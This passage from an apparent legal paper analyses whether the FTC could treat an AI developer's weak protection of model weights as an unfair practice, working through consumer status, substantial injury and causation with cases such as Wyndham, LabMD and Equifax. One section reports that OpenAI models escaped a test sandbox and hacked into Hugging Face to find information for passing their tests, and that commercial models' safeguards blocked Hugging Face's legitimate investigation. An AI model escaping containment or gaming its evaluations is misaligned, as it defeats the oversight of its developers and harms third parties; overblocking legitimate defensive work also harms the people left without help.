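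Subsection (n) does not require an earlier link between the victim and the company. A developer might accept that strangers can be consumers and still insist on such a link, since some companies in earlier cases handled their victims' data. Accusearch sold records about its victims, and Qchex printed its victims' account numbers. The credit bureau Equifax, which settled with the Commission in 2019, held files on the roughly 147 million people whose data hackers took in 2017, though most of them had never chosen to deal with it. An AI developer may hold nothing about the pensioner whom criminals rob with its stolen model. But the people who received spam from Pricewert's botnets had no earlier link with Pricewert, and Philip Morris held no files on the children. The distance between developer and victim matters more to causation, which also involves the thief's own choices.

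### Businesses, public bodies and foreigners

Criminals with a stolen model would steal from companies as well as individuals. The developer could reasonably argue that companies do not count as injured consumers, because the present test lacks the 1964 phrase "competitors or other businessmen", which is broad enough to include a shopkeeper who loses money to a fraudster.

Courts have not read the omission that way. In *FTC v. IFC Credit Corp.* (2008), a federal trial court in Chicago rejected the argument that small businesses and religious and other non-profit organisations that had rented telephone equipment could not be consumers. The court saw no reason to treat them differently from a family that did the same. McKeown listed Goldman Sachs and the University of Chicago among Qchex's victims. Herrine reports that federal agencies have more recently used the ban on unfair practices to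 protect gig workers and small-business borrowers.

The Chicago court gave weight to the Commission's long-standing view of the word, and Herrine describes decades in which judges mostly deferred to the agency on what is unfair. Judges may defer less now, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what a statute means, even if the agency's reading is reasonable.

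Public bodies can be victims in the same way as businesses. Qchex's users drew cheques on accounts belonging to the Federal Communications Commission and, as McKeown noted, the FTC itself. Both agencies were hurt as holders of bank accounts, as a city would be if its payroll account were emptied. Whether an organisation counts as a consumer should depend on what it was doing when it was hurt. It would be a large step to treat the Department of Defense as a consumer because a rival has gained a military advantage, since an army that loses its technical lead has not lost anything as a customer.

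Hospitals qualify as consumers fairly easily under this test, because they buy software, equipment and network services, and an attack that disables those things hurts them as users. The Commission would seldom need to prove this, since the patients are individuals and their injuries are far more serious than the hospital's lost revenue.

Congress expressly provided for foreign victims in paragraph 45(a)(4) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The paragraph extends the Commission's power to practices involving foreign commerce if they are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States or involve "material conduct" there. It makes all the Commission's remedies available, including restitution to "domestic or foreign victims". It does not define "consumers", but offering restitution to foreigners would make little sense if they could not be injured consumers.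 An American developer's servers and staff are mostly in the United States, so its security failures are material conduct there, and the Commission could count foreign victims' losses as well as those of Americans.

This power expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress extends it again, as it has more than once since enacting it in 2006. A contested case that began today could easily run past that date, so a cautious FTC would allege enough American injury for its complaint to stand without the foreign victims.

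### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how an AI developer can harm a company that is not acting as its customer. OpenAI announced on 21 July that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had hacked into Hugging Face the week before. Hugging Face runs a large public library of AI models and data. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, gives OpenAI's explanation. Its staff were testing the models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. The models got out through a flaw in the sandbox and looked for information that would help them pass the tests.

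Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests, so it completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Even if Hugging Face was paying OpenAI for some service at the time, that had nothing to do with the harm. It was harmed because it owned a website that the models targeted.

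The Commission confirmed about ten weeks later that it was investigating OpenAI. A case built on this incident would avoid one difficulty of the stolen-model cases, because OpenAI's own models did the damage and no thief came between the company and the victim. But consumer injury would be harder to show. Sherman's account mentions no individual who lost money or private data, so the only known injury is the cost to Hugging Face of responding. Hugging Face had not bought a defective product, nor had it lost money from an account, as Goldman Sachs had. The Commission could argue that Hugging Face was a user of computer networks, but so is every business, and a judge might well decide that the two companies should settle the dispute themselves. If the models had copied the passwords of Hugging Face's users, the Commission could have named ordinary consumers in its complaint.

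### Why the public interest is not enough

The Commission's lawyers might hope to avoid having to show injury to "consumers" by relying on Section 45(b), which allows the Commission to issue a complaint only if a proceeding "would be to the interest of the public". The theft of a frontier model is plainly a matter of public interest.

The Supreme Court explained this requirement in a case about window shades. Sammons had long made and sold shades in Washington as "The Shade Shop", and he rented part of a store from a firm of decorators, Hooper & Klesner. In November 1915 he broke their agreement and moved four doors away. After threats of violence, Sammons had Klesner arrested. Out of spite, the decorators opened their own shade business in the space he had left and put "Shade Shop" on the windows. The Commission found that this confused buyers all over the city, and that the decorators'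 employees sometimes let customers believe they were in Sammons's shop. It ordered Klesner to stop using the name.

Brandeis (1929), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Klesner*, rejected the FTC's case without deciding whether Klesner had acted unfairly. He held that the public interest must be "specific and substantial", and that proof of confused or even deceived buyers did not establish it. The dispute was private, and Sammons could bring his own lawsuit. Among the situations Brandeis said would qualify is a practice that causes serious and widespread loss in total, but where each victim loses too little to justify suing. Much consumer fraud fits this description.

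*Klesner* makes the public interest an additional requirement for the Commission. The buyers in that case had a grievance, but the case still failed because too little was at stake for the public. A national security case would have the opposite problem, because much would be at stake for the public but no buyers would be injured. Meeting one requirement cannot make up for failing the other, since section 45(b) controls when the Commission may start a case and subsection (n) controls what it may call unfair. Congress added subsection (n) 65 years after *Klesner* to restrain the agency, and it would add no restraint if the Commission could satisfy it by showing the same public interest it already had to show before filing any complaint.

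One passage in the opinion looks more helpful to the Commission. Brandeis noted that the public interest may exist even if a practice violates nobody's private rights, and he cited a case in which the Commission had suppressed a practice as contrary to public policy. But that case was about unfair competition, and since 1994 the Commission has not been allowed to use public policy as its primary basis for calling a practice unfair.

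### Whether the whole nation can be a consumer

If the public interest cannot replace consumer injury, the Commission could still argue that collective harm is a small injury to every consumer. Every American buys things and depends on a functioning country, and each becomes slightly less safe when a rival state gains a dangerous model. The FTC accepted in 1980 that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, as can a significant risk of concrete harm. It also told a court in the Pricewert case that botnets injured the public at large. On this view, an injury still counts when it affects the entire population.

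Recent history gives the argument some support. Herrine points out that predatory mortgage lending, a classic consumer problem, helped cause the global financial crisis of 2007. He also cites work by the law professor Rory Van Loo on what consumer law does for the environment, the economy and public health. Someone who accepts these wider effects of consumer protection may find it artificial to exclude national security.

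The argument looks even stronger when the expected deaths are counted. Suppose a theft raised every American's chance of dying in an attack by one in ten million. Across about 340 million people, that is 34 expected deaths, slightly more than the 30 in the outage case. It would be strange for the law to take deaths in known hospitals seriously but ignore these merely because nobody can say in advance who will die.

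That example depends on the figure of one in ten million. If the Commission could prove that figure, the harm would be a sum of individual risks to life, and no one would need a special theory about the nation. Nobody has such a figure in the silent case, so the claim that each consumer is "less safe" only restates the claim that the country is worse off.

The objection to this argument is that it leaves the word "consumers" with no meaning. Every resident of the United States is a consumer of something, so if one harm to the nation counts as harm to consumers, every harm to the nation does. Tax evasion would qualify because it raises other people's taxes. So would selling secrets to a foreign government, or running a factory that damages the climate. Courts try to read statutes so that each word has some effect, and Hartz applied that rule to the phrase "creation or development" in the Accusearch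 case. After Pertschuk talked of pursuing polluters and tax cheats, Congress is very unlikely to have chosen a word that would let the Commission pursue them.

The mortgage example does not settle this question, because lenders hurt individual borrowers before the wider economy suffered. An unfairness case against them would have had plenty of injured consumers even if the banks had survived. The FTC's own practice also suggests restraint. In 1980, it said it had refused to write a rule requiring fuller disclosure about aerosol propellants because other bodies with more suitable expertise were already studying whether fluorocarbons were safe. The main fear was that fluorocarbons would destroy the ozone layer, which also protects people who never bought aerosols.

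The second argument is the better one. It gives the Commission a broad but usable definition: a consumer is anyone who suffers a loss of their own as a buyer or user of a product or service, whoever supplied it. This covers the telephone subscribers in Accusearch, the account holders in Neovi and the recipients of Pricewert's spam. The children in Philip Morris fit this definition less well, though the danger to them came from a consumer product. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot that someone had hacked with a stolen model would be a hard case, since she was not using a product or service at the time. Most judges would probably protect her anyway, and the example of the children would help them justify it.

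### Who the consumers are in the test cases

The Commission should have little trouble in the fraud case, because the victims are people with bank accounts, like those in Neovi. Their losses of $1.5 billion a month are nearly four times what Qchex's frozen accounts drew in six years. A careful complaint would list individuals first and businesses separately, so that a ruling that excluded businesses would reduce the total without ending the case. The developer's better defence is that it was merely careless, whereas Qchex had been warned. To answer that, the Commission would want evidence that the developer's own staff had told it how easily someone could take the weights.

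The outage case also has clear consumers, because the 30 patients who died and everyone whose treatment the attack delayed were using hospital services. The Commission could reasonably add the hospitals' own costs. It should leave out the collective harm, however alarming, because it adds nothing that counts under subsection (n). The developer may also point to a footnote in the 1980 letter, where the FTC conceded that it might not be the right agency to act on a health and safety matter that belongs mainly to another agency. That is a reason for the Commission to hesitate, but the patients are still consumers.

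The silent case fails at this step because the foreign state has taken no money from any American's bank account and has disabled nothing that Americans use. The Commission could easily satisfy section 45(b) and still have no injured consumer to name.

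## Which harms from stolen weights count as substantial injury

Once the Commission has identified injured consumers, it has to show that they suffered a "substantial injury". The FTC's 1980 letter is again the best guide.

The letter's standard examples are financial harms. The Holland Furnace Company's servicemen took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services. Other consumers bought defective goods on credit and still owed the lender. Risks to health and safety also count under the letter, but trivial, speculative and most emotional harms do not, so the Commission would not ban an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers.

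The footnotes make exceptions to each of these exclusions. Small harms to many people can count, as can significant risks of concrete harm. Emotional effects might count in an extreme case where the Commission could also prove a tangible injury. The letter compares such a case to the harassing late-night calls that Congress had forbidden debt collectors to make. Public anxiety about a hostile state with a powerful AI model would not qualify.

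### Sorting the harms

| Harm from the stolen model | Kind of injury | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Money | Yes |
| Attacks on hospitals and utilities | Health and safety, money | Yes |
| Help with biological weapons | Risk to health and safety | If the risk is significant |
| Foreign surveillance | Privacy, sometimes money or safety | Probably, for the people watched |
| Lost military advantage | Collective harm | No |
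| Lost commercial lead | The developer's own money | No |

Fraud is the easiest harm to classify as substantial injury, and it can still qualify when banks refund some victims. In the Qchex case, the Ninth Circuit took account of the time and effort account holders spent getting their money back. A refund also moves the loss to the bank, which may recover it from all its customers through higher fees.

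Deaths in the outage case are a substantial injury, but they may be hard to count. A cyberattack on a hospital usually kills indirectly, for example because ambulances have to drive further or doctors can't see a patient's records. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. They compared death rates and could not say which patients would otherwise have lived. An expert witness could make a similar estimate for the 50 hospitals in the outage case, and the harm would still be aggregated even though nobody could identify the patients it had killed. An attack on a power company could cause both kinds of injury, killing a few people who rely on ventilators at home and spoiling the food in a million refrigerators.

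A stolen model might also help someone with modest training make a dangerous pathogen. Death from disease is a concrete harm, so the dispute would be over whether the risk is significant or speculative. The Commission could cite International Harvester, where an accident rate below 0.001% was enough because the injuries were so serious. But in that case fuel geysering had already burned people, so there were incidents to count. For a biological attack, the Commission would need evidence about the particular model, such as tests by the developer showing that it helps novices with the steps they usually get wrong. How probable the attack must be depends on how "likely" is interpreted.

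Surveillance is harder to classify. A foreign intelligence service could use the stolen model to read millions of intercepted messages and pick out exiles, officials or people in debt. Anyone whose messages it reads has lost some privacy, and anyone it then blackmails may also lose money. But the service probably obtained the messages without the model, and the developer would argue that the interception caused the injury. The victims may also never find out that the service read their messages.

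The loss of a military advantage is a collective harm, which the letter does not cover. If war broke out, American soldiers might die because the enemy had the model. Those deaths would be individual harms, but a complaint filed today would have to assume a war that may never happen, so the harm is speculative.

The developer may care most about losing its commercial lead, since it may have spent billions of dollars on a model that the thief got for nothing. But the Commission would be suing the same business that suffered this injury. Consumers might benefit for a while if the thief sold cheap access to the model. The Commission could argue that thefts discourage investment and so deprive consumers of better products later, but it would struggle to show which consumers had lost what.

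### What the fraud case costs each household

Suppose the head start in the fraud case lasts six months. At $1.5 billion a month, the extra losses come to $9 billion, or roughly $69 for each of about 130 million American households.

In the Orkin case, about $7 a year from each customer was enough to count as substantial injury. The average household's loss here is ten times as large, and there are more than 600 times as many households as there were Orkin contracts. Even an 18-day head start would cost the average household $7.

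The $69 is only an average. Orkin took a similar amount from every customer, whereas fraudsters take a lot from some people and nothing from most. If the average victim lost $3,000, there would be three million victims, or about one household in 43. The Commission should lead with the victims' actual losses, because a $3,000 loss is substantial even without the rule about small harms. That rule is more useful for losses that banks absorb and then pass on, since these reach most households in small amounts. A complaint can include both kinds of loss as long as it doesn't count the same dollar twice.

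The Commission would also have to show that the losses would not have happened without the stolen weights. Americans reported losing about $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, or slightly more than $1 billion a month. Another $1.5 billion a month would more than double that figure, so the increase would be obvious if victims reported their losses. The developer would reply that criminals were also getting better at using other AI models.

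### Why the silent case cannot be divided

A lawyer might apply the same arithmetic to the silent case. If the government spent $9 billion on new defences to make up for the theft, that would also come to $69 per household.

But the $9 billion in the fraud case is the sum of what victims lost, so dividing it gives the average loss, while the total in the silent case is a government budget. If Congress spent nothing, the lawyer's figure would fall to zero even though the country would be in more danger. Households would also bear the spending as taxpayers, so it would not count as a loss to consumers.

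A more sophisticated lawyer might commission a survey asking households how much they would pay to undo the theft. Economists use such surveys to value things that have no market price, such as wilderness. If the average answer was $69, the total would again be $9 billion, but it would no longer depend on what Congress did. However, the survey would measure how much people value national security, and someone could give a high figure without having lost any money or health.

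Under the small-harm rule, each person's injury can be small, but each person must still be injured. The whole population shares national security, and nobody could restore it for one household without also restoring it for the neighbours. If investigators later traced particular frauds or attacks to the foreign state's copy of the model, they would have individual losses to add up.

### Equifax and the Chinese military

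The Commission has already brought a case over a theft that the US government later blamed on a foreign military. In March 2017, the credit bureau Equifax received an alert about a critical flaw in software behind one of its databases. Its security team ordered staff to fix every vulnerable system within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had. Hackers got in through the unrepaired database, found administrators' passwords in an unprotected file, and moved around the network for months. They took the names and birth dates of at least 147 million people, along with 145.5 million Social Security numbers.

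When the FTC (2019) announced its complaint against Equifax and the settlement in July 2019, it described the harm as the exposure of personal information that "could lead to identity theft and fraud". It attributed the intrusion to "multiple hackers" and did not mention a foreign state. The CFPB, a federal regulator of consumer finance, alleged in a parallel complaint substantial injury "to consumers whose data was stolen". Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million and possibly up to $700 million. Up to $425 million of that was for consumers, including those who had spent time or money protecting themselves.

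In February 2020, the Justice Department announced charges against four members of China's military for allegedly conspiring to break into Equifax's network, according to Security Magazine's *Lessons learned from the Equifax data breach*. Attorney General William Barr warned that such stolen data could help China choose intelligence targets and develop AI. The FBI's deputy director said the bureau had not seen anyone use the Equifax data to target people, though this might still happen. No confirmed use of the data has become public since.

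If the indictment is right, Equifax closely resembles the silent case, because a foreign state took something valuable from a careless company and apparently kept it for its own purposes. The FTC still obtained one of its largest data-security settlements, without arguing that the breach had harmed the nation.

It could do this because the stolen files were about individual people. Anyone with the files could impersonate those people, regardless of who stole them, and many of those people reasonably paid for credit monitoring. Model weights do not contain a file on each member of the public, although a model may memorise fragments of personal data during training. Consumers also cannot buy anything comparable to credit monitoring to protect themselves against a stolen model. The Commission can use Equifax to show that a thief's connection to a foreign government does not excuse poor security,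 but it needs a different basis for showing substantial injury.

The Equifax case also has limited legal weight because the company settled. The settlement did not depend on unfairness alone, because the FTC also charged Equifax with deception and with breaking the Safeguards Rule, which requires financial institutions to maintain a security programme.

### Military sites in the location-data cases

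In December 2024 the FTC announced settlements with two data brokers that sold records of where people's phones had been. According to the FTC, Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. The FTC alleged that the other broker, Mobilewalla, collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020. A buyer of such data could follow a soldier's phone from a base to the soldier's home.

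Officials emphasised this danger when they announced the cases. Lina Khan, then the Commission's chair, warned that data brokers could expose "the precise locations where service members are stationed". In a statement printed in the Federal Register (2024), she began by citing a report that foreign states could easily obtain material for blackmailing military personnel, lawmakers and judges. She also mentioned lawmakers' concern that data from online advertising auctions threatened national security.

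The Commission based its charges on harm to individuals. Its published analysis of the Mobilewalla complaint lists five unfair practices, none based on injury to the nation or the armed forces. The Commission described the injury as a loss of privacy about people's daily movements and a greater risk that others would learn of those movements. On one count it added that consumers might be afraid to exercise their First Amendment rights. The complaint also listed "stigma, discrimination, physical violence, emotional distress, and other harms", as quoted in the National Law Review, and the law firm Davis+Gilbert quotes the same words from the Gravy complaint.

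The two orders bar the brokers from selling data about visits to sensitive places, which include military installations as well as clinics and churches. The orders therefore protect a service member, like a patient, as an individual whose movements are private. They may well make the country safer too, but the Commission did not need to prove that.

The FTC also treated national security as a reason to let the government buy brokers' data that the agency considered too dangerous for ordinary companies to trade. The final Gravy order, which the FTC (2025) approved unanimously, lets the companies sell sensitive location data in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement. The FTC noted that Venntel sold its data only to public-sector customers such as government contractors.

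The commissioners in the Mobilewalla case disagreed about how broadly to define injury. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the following month, agreed that selling precise location data linked to a person obviously risked substantial injury, and said the theft of such data would be "catastrophic to the consumer". But he doubted the charge that Mobilewalla had unfairly kept data indefinitely. That charge is the closest to a complaint about weak security, because part of the alleged injury was a greater risk of disclosure. Ferguson accepted that keeping data longer increases the risk, but he found no standard in the statute for how long was too long. Melissa Holyoak dissented from the whole case, calling the complaint "remarkably sparse" on how collecting the data had itself caused substantial injury.

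A complaint about model weights would probably face both objections. The Commission could answer Ferguson's by pointing to precautions that careful developers already take. To answer Holyoak's, it would have to explain how poor protection of weights could lead to a consumer's loss.

### Whether exposure to risk is an injury

The two settlements left Holyoak's objection untested. A third data broker, Kochava, litigated, and its case led to two rulings on when a risk counts as an injury.

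The Commission sued Kochava in August 2022 for selling location data that could reveal visits to places such as reproductive health clinics. Bloomberg Law's *Kochava Inc. Settles Location Data Trade Practice Suit With FTC* (2026) describes the Commission's two theories of injury as invasion of privacy and exposure to "secondary harm". Secondary harm is harm a buyer might cause by using the data, such as by stalking someone.

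In May 2023 a federal trial court in Idaho dismissed the complaint but let the Commission amend it. The court accepted that a privacy violation could be an injury under subsection (n), as Khan later pointed out in the Mobilewalla case. It also accepted that a company might injure consumers by exposing them to secondary harm. But the Commission had alleged only that such harm was possible, and it needed to allege a significant risk of it.

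The Commission filed a more detailed complaint in June 2023. Kochava again asked the court to dismiss the case, and the court refused in February 2024, as Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) recounts. The court pointed to how detailed the data were and how little Kochava had done to anonymise them. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the Commission had not yet proved that anyone was at risk.

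It never had to, because the parties reported a settlement in February 2026, and on 4 May the Commission filed the agreed terms with the court. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Kochava neither admits nor denies the allegations. The order treats military and federal law enforcement sites as sensitive locations, and it exempts data that federal agencies use for national security. The Yale Journal on Regulation (2026) calls the outcome a victory for the FTC's unfairness and privacy law. It is a practical victory, but it leaves two preliminary rulings by one trial court as the main authority on whether risk is an injury.

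The privacy theory would not help much with stolen weights, because the theft by itself reveals little or nothing about any consumer. The Commission would have to rely on the risk of secondary harm, and the 2023 ruling shows that it can't just list things a thief might do. In the fraud case, it could show that criminals already use AI to defraud people and that this model becomes very effective for fraud once someone removes the safeguards. In the outage case, evidence that the same foreign state had already attacked hospitals would help.

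In the silent case, the Commission could not show a significant risk of concrete harm just by proving that a theft was almost certain. It would also need to show how the foreign state was likely to use the model to harm some consumer, and using it for military and intelligence work does not establish such a harm.

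## Proving that weak security is likely to cause the injury

The unfairness test covers a practice only if it "causes or is likely to cause" the injury. Weak security leads to public harm only if someone decides to steal the weights and someone decides to harm the public with them.

The Commission would therefore have to prove that the developer's poor security would lead to the theft of the weights, and that the thief could run the model, which requires specialised chips and some engineering skill. It would also have to prove that the thief, or someone who buys a copy, would use the model in a way that harms consumers. Finally, it would have to prove that those consumers would not have suffered the same harm anyway, from criminals using other models or from a state with other means of attack.

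Each uncertain step between weak security and injury makes the injury less likely. The test cases fix the chance of theft at 5% a year and stipulate what the thief does, but in a real case both would be in dispute. Suppose the evidence showed that a thief had an 80% chance of getting the model to run, and then a 50% chance of using it to cause harm that consumers would otherwise have escaped. The chance of injury in any year would be 5% × 80% × 50%, or 2%. The developer's lawyers would try to add steps, and the Commission's lawyers would point out that some steps are correlated, since a gang that can break into a frontier developer can probably also rent the chips to run the stolen model.

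### The hotel breaches

The leading case on hackers is *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The Commission alleged that hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. In April 2008 they entered a Phoenix hotel's network, guessed passwords until they reached an administrator's account on the company's network, and sent details of more than 500,000 accounts to a domain in Russia. In March 2009 hackers took card details for about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed two months later, after customers complained of fraudulent charges, and found the same malicious software used the year before. In late 2009 hackers took the card details of another 69,000 customers from 28 hotels.

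According to the complaint, the thefts affected more than 619,000 consumers and led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham had let hotels store card numbers in readable text and had not put firewalls between their systems and the internet. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros".

Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimised the business itself. Judge Ambro, who wrote the opinion, could think of no authority for that principle. Wyndham also warned that the Commission might next sue supermarkets for leaving banana peels on the floor, and Ambro replied that a supermarket should hardly be immune if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels. He held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else's act was the more immediate cause. This follows negligence law, under which a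 crime does not excuse a careless party if the danger of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Wyndham had not claimed that the intrusions were unforeseeable, and Ambro thought that claim would have been especially implausible for the second and third.

Developers guard their weights because they expect people to try to steal and misuse them, so Ambro's rule suits weight theft well. Anthropic's risk report discussed state attackers, so the company could hardly claim that an attack by one was unforeseeable. Under *Wyndham* and the ruling against Qchex, a developer would have a poor defence if it relied only on the thief's crime.

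The developer could still argue that its weak security is further removed from the harm than Wyndham's was. A stolen card number has one obvious use, and a criminal needs almost nothing else to commit the fraud. Someone with a stolen model has to choose among many uses and then do a lot of work. Wyndham had also injured its own customers after publishing a privacy policy that overstated its security, and Judge Ambro counted this against the company.

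*Wyndham* is also limited procedurally, because the court assumed that the Commission's allegations were true and declined to decide whether the complaint adequately alleged every part of the unfairness test. Wyndham settled later that year, so the Commission never had to prove at trial that the company's failings had caused the fraud.

### Whether better security would have stopped the theft

The LabMD case shows that the Commission can fail to prove that weak security exposed consumers' records even when criminals have those records. CDT's *LabMD v. FTC* recounts that in 2012 police in Sacramento searched the home of suspected identity thieves and found 40 LabMD "day sheets" with information on about 600 patients. According to the FTC, the administrative judge ruled that the agency's lawyers had not proved that any failure of LabMD's computer security had exposed those papers. The commissioners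 reversed his decision but did not treat the Sacramento papers as a separate ground for finding LabMD's conduct unfair.

The best evidence in a case over stolen weights would be the developer's access logs. If they show that one engineer copied the weights without anyone's approval, the Commission can tie the theft directly to a failing alleged in its sample charge. But the logs may be missing, either because the thief erased them or because the developer never kept them.

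If nobody knows how the thief got the weights, the Commission could rely on statistics. The $400 million upgrade would have cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%, preventing about four in five thefts, so there is about an 80% chance that it would have stopped this one. The Commission usually has to show only that a fact is more likely than not, so 80% would be enough if the judge accepted the estimates. An upgrade that cut the yearly chance only to 3% would have had a 40% chance of stopping the theft, which would not be enough.

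Some judges distrust purely statistical proof of what happened on a particular occasion. Investigators should still look for missing logs, because a developer that cannot tell who copied its weights has a security failing that the Commission can charge.

### What "likely" means

The Commission's own judge and its commissioners disagreed over the word "likely" in LabMD, and an appeals court then doubted the commissioners' reading.

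D. Michael Chappell, the administrative law judge, dismissed the complaint in November 2015. *FTC complaint dismissed in LabMD data security case* (Wagner, 2015) quotes his view that "likely" means probable, not merely possible. He found no proof that anyone except the security firm Tiversa had downloaded the patient file. He also rejected the broader theory that everyone whose information LabMD held was likely to suffer injury because its network was "at risk" of a future breach. This theory is the part of LabMD closest to a case about weights that nobody has yet stolen.

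The commissioners overruled him in July 2016. As Cooley's *FTC Commissioners Find LabMD's Failure to Implement Data Security Practices "Unfair"* (2016) explains, they asked whether there was a "significant risk" of injury, considering both its probability and its severity. A practice could be unfair even if injury was unlikely, provided that the possible injury was large. They also judged the risk as it stood when the practice occurred. Arnall Golden Gregory's *FTC Establishes a Low Bar for Consumer Harm in Data Security Cases* reports that they gave little weight to the lack of reported victims because LabMD had never told the patients about the exposure.

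The FTC's *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2017) defended this reading on appeal by treating "likely to cause substantial injury" as one phrase that covers probability and seriousness together. Some courts take a similar approach to temporary injunctions, accepting a smaller chance of eventual success if the threatened harm is greater. But the agency also called the argument about low probability a "smokescreen", because the commissioners had found a high chance of harm in LabMD. With millions of people on the file-sharing network, even a one-in-a-million chance that any given user would download the file could produce many downloads over several months. The commissioners did not need their more ambitious reading to decide the case.

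In the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), three judges expressed doubts about the Commission's reading of "likely" and suspended its order while LabMD appealed. They consulted the same dictionaries as the commissioners and concluded that something with a low likelihood is not "likely". They accepted that the Commission could reasonably reject LabMD's definition, which required a "high probability". Their threshold is therefore somewhere between low and high, but they did not give it a number.

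The judges needed to find only that LabMD had raised a serious legal question, so their 2016 order did not settle what "likely" means. The court's 2018 decision did not settle it either, because it threw out the Commission's order on other grounds. The judges were sceptical even though courts in 2016 still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of its statute. *Loper Bright* has since ended that deference, so their doubts count for more today.

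The Commission's one other textual argument is that a significant risk is itself an injury, since its 1980 letter describes an injury as substantial if it "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". On this reading, poor security has already caused the injury, and the Commission need not show that anything further is likely. But the words "or is likely to cause" would then be almost redundant, because nearly every practice likely to cause harm also creates a risk of it. A court wary of the commissioners' reading would probably see this argument as another version of it.

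### Rare fires and a single theft

The commissioners relied heavily on International Harvester, the 1984 case about tractors that could spray burning fuel. WilmerHale, a law firm, notes that they called it "the quintessential unfairness case" in their LabMD opinion. There was only about one accident for every 100,000 tractors over 40 years, but the possible injuries included death and disfigurement.

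LabMD objected that the tractors had already injured people. The FTC answered that the 1984 decision expressly allowed cases based on likely injury, so the Commission could have acted before the first accident. It also cited the Philip Morris case about razor blades, where the risk to any one child was low and no child had been hurt.

A 5% chance of theft is 5,000 times the accident rate in International Harvester, but that rate was the risk for each tractor. With a million tractors in use, a rate of 0.001% produces about ten accidents, so it was almost certain that somebody would be burned. The same is true of LabMD's file, which millions of people could download, and probably of a large mailing of razor blades. In these cases many small and largely separate chances added up to a high chance that someone would be hurt.

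The theft of a model is a single event, so its chance remains 5% however many consumers it threatens. Criminals may rob millions of people with the model if it is stolen, and none if it isn't. International Harvester is good authority for protecting people from a harm that will strike very few of them, but much weaker authority for acting when there will probably be no victims.

The Commission could try adding up the risk over years instead of across people. If the chance of theft stays at 5% a year, it reaches 14% over three years, 40% over ten and just over 50% over fourteen. Subsection (n) does not set a period, and an order may last twenty years, over which the chance would be 64%. The developer would answer that nobody will be guarding the same model in the same way in 2040. A judge might accept two or three years, which is about how long a practice tends to last in this industry, but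 the chance of theft over that period is well below 50%.

### A 5% chance before and after the theft

The table applies each reading to the fraud and outage cases. In the middle column, nobody has stolen the weights. In the last column, someone has stolen them, but no consumer has been hurt yet.

| Reading of "likely" | Before a theft, at 5% a year | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Chappell (2015): probable | Not met | Met if harm to consumers is more likely than not |
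| Commissioners (2016): significant risk, given the seriousness | Probably met | Met |
| Eleventh Circuit judges (2016): more than a low likelihood | Probably not met | Probably met, with good evidence of the thief's plans |

Before a theft, the Commission has a good chance only under the commissioners' reading. In the fraud case with a three-month head start, a 5% chance each year of losing $4.5 billion is an expected loss of $225 million a year. In the outage case, a 5% chance each year of 30 deaths is an expected 1.5 deaths a year. Most people would call either a significant risk, but they would also agree that a theft in the coming year is unlikely, and Congress required that the injury be "likely."

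Once consumers have been hurt, the Commission can rely on the word "causes" in the unfairness test and need not prove that injury was likely. Consumers have already been hurt in both the fraud and outage cases, so the old 5% figure matters mainly as evidence that the theft was foreseeable.

The question is harder between the theft and the first injury. A judge could treat the theft as certain, since it has happened, and ask only how likely the remaining steps to injury are. But in LabMD the commissioners insisted on judging a practice by the risk at the time, not by later events. That rule helped them when no victims came forward. A developer could now use it to argue that the risk was only 5% when it left the weights unguarded.

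The Commission's best answer is that a theft is evidence of how large the risk was beforehand. Suppose the Commission's expert had estimated the yearly chance of theft at 5%, the developer's expert had estimated it at 1%, and a judge had found the two estimates equally credible. If a theft then occurs within the year, the judge should consider the Commission's estimate five times as probable as the developer's.

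The silent case doesn't meet any of the readings, before or after the theft, because there is no evidence that the foreign state will hurt a consumer. The case also gets weaker with time. The Eleventh Circuit judges thought it improbable that someone who had downloaded LabMD's file years earlier and never used it would use it before the appeal ended. A developer could make the same argument about a foreign state that had held a model for two years without any sign of harm to consumers.

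### How long the head start lasts

The last step is to compare the victims' losses with what would have happened anyway. Once the head start is over, the criminals in the fraud case could commit the same frauds with a free model, so later losses no longer count as injury caused by the weak security, even if the criminals keep using the stolen copy.

The length of the head start depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the stolen one, and the lag can differ by skill. For the test cases, suppose the best open-weight models are three months behind the best commercial models in general ability and six months behind in hacking.

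The six-month figure would suit the outage case, since disabling a hospital takes hacking skill. Fraud depends on skills like writing persuasively and keeping up thousands of conversations at once, so the three-month figure probably fits that case better. With a three-month head start, the extra losses would be $4.5 billion, half the total for six months, and the average household would lose about $35 instead of $69.

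Both figures start from models that the public can already use, but a thief inside a developer's network would look for the stronger models that the developer keeps for its own staff. If the stolen model was four months from release and the three-month gap held, the head start would be about seven months and the losses would be $10.5 billion. If the model had already been on sale for two months, the head start would be one month and the losses would be $1.5 billion. The Commission would therefore have to establish which model the thief took and when, not just how far open-weight models generally lag.

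The developer has an incentive to argue for a short head start but may be reluctant to. Its lawyers would have to say that rivals were about to give away an equally good model, and the company may have told investors that its lead was large and would last. The Commission could ask for those statements.

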